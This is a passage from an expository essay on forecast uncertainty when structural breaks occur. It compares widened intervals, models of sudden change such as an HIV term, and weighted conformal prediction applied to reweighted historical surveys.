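This replaces the original assumption with a weaker one, that the next period resembles a random draw from the past periods, breaks included. Even if that is true, a few periods give little protection. With k past periods, the chance that the next one is worse than all of them is 1/(k + 1), which is 25% for three periods. Reducing it to 5% takes 19 periods, or 95 years of data if each lasts five years, and the cooking-fuel record covers only 28 years.

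### Wider tails

Another response is to widen the intervals. Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points in calm periods and 10 in periods with a break, and that one period in five has a break. If the errors are normal within each kind of period, two possible 95% intervals perform as follows.

| Interval | Coverage in calm periods | Coverage in periods with a break | Overall coverage |
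|---|---|---|---|
| ± 7.8 points, set from calm periods | 95% | 57% | 87% |
| ± 11.8 points, set from all periods | 99.7% | 76% | 95% |

The second interval has the right coverage on average, but it is 50% wider than the first. It is too wide in calm periods and too narrow in periods with breaks. A modeller who tests it on a calm period will find coverage of nearly 100% and may well narrow it back to the first interval. Over-coverage in a single test period is therefore not always a fault, but to defend it the modeller has to say in advance how often breaks occur and how large they are.

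The rate of breaks is difficult to estimate. If a 28-year record contains two breaks, and they occur at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 26% a year. The width of the forecast's tails then depends mostly on the modeller's judgement.

### Models that allow sudden change

Adding the cause of a break to the model can keep the intervals narrow where that cause is absent. The HIV term does this because it is zero in countries without a generalised epidemic. In Germany, for example, it made almost no difference to the forecast.

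A model that includes a known cause needs a forecast of that cause as well. Godwin and Raftery used 1,000 possible paths for HIV prevalence but only one for ART coverage, so their intervals leave out the uncertainty about treatment. UNAIDS, the UN agency whose estimates they used, has software that projects HIV epidemics, but its advisers consider projections more than five years ahead unreliable, according to Sharrow and colleagues. Including one known cause also doesn't help predict the effects of a new one, so a model with an HIV term would not have anticipated COVID-19.

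A more general method is to let the trend jump at random times. The modeller doesn't need a list of causes, but does have to estimate the rate and size of the jumps from the same few past breaks. Some modellers instead take crises out of the trend. The United Nations' *WPP2022 Methodology* (2022) describes accounting separately for deaths in epidemics and conflicts, so that a bad year doesn't distort the long-run path. If the intervals are meant to include future crises, the modeller has to add them back.

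### Reweighting old surveys

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval directly from past errors, without assuming that they are normal. Its usual guarantee requires the new case to resemble a random draw from the old ones, and a changing population violates this. Lee, Jung and Hong (2026), in *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction*, adapted a version that corrects for some of the change. They wanted to predict people's cholesterol today from an American health survey that had measured it only in earlier years. A simplified version goes like this:

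1. Fit a prediction rule to half of the old respondents.
2. Apply it to the other half and record the size of each error.
3. Give each error a weight w(x), which is how common people with characteristics x are in today's population relative to the old sample.
4. For a 90% interval, use the weighted 90th percentile of the errors as the margin on either side of each new prediction.

In step 4 the method also counts the new person, whose error it treats as infinite. This widens the margin slightly and guarantees at least 90% coverage in samples of any size if the weights are correct.

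Suppose 70% of the earlier respondents lived in rural areas, but only half of the population does now. If the prediction was wrong by more than 10 units for 5% of rural respondents and 20% of urban ones, a margin of 10 units would miss 9.5% of the earlier sample but 12.5% of people today. Weighting rural respondents by 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71 and urban ones by 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67 widens the margin until it misses 10% of people today. With these uneven weights, 1,000 respondents are only about as informative as 840 equally weighted ones.

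In simulations, Lee and colleagues' method had coverage close to the nominal level, while the coverage of existing methods that adjust only for groups could be far too high or too low. But they had to estimate the weights, and the method's guarantee weakens as the errors in those weights grow. The old sample must also include every kind of person found today, because weighting can't correct for a group that nobody interviewed.

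The method predicts outcomes for individuals in a population whose characteristics a current survey has measured. Someone forecasting cooking fuels for 2030 has no such survey and would have to forecast incomes and urbanisation first. For countries, a modeller could weight past forecast errors by how closely each country at the time resembled countries today. For fertility, this would give more weight to very low levels, which made up 3% to 5% of the record at the cutoffs Ciganda and colleagues used and 8% by 2023. But the reweighted errors would still come mostly from Europe around 2000.

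Reweighting also assumes that people with the same characteristics behave as they did before. If a government starts to subsidise bottled gas, rural and urban households may both switch from wood while the mix of households stays the same. All the weights would then equal 1, and the intervals would be the same as those from the old survey, before the subsidy.
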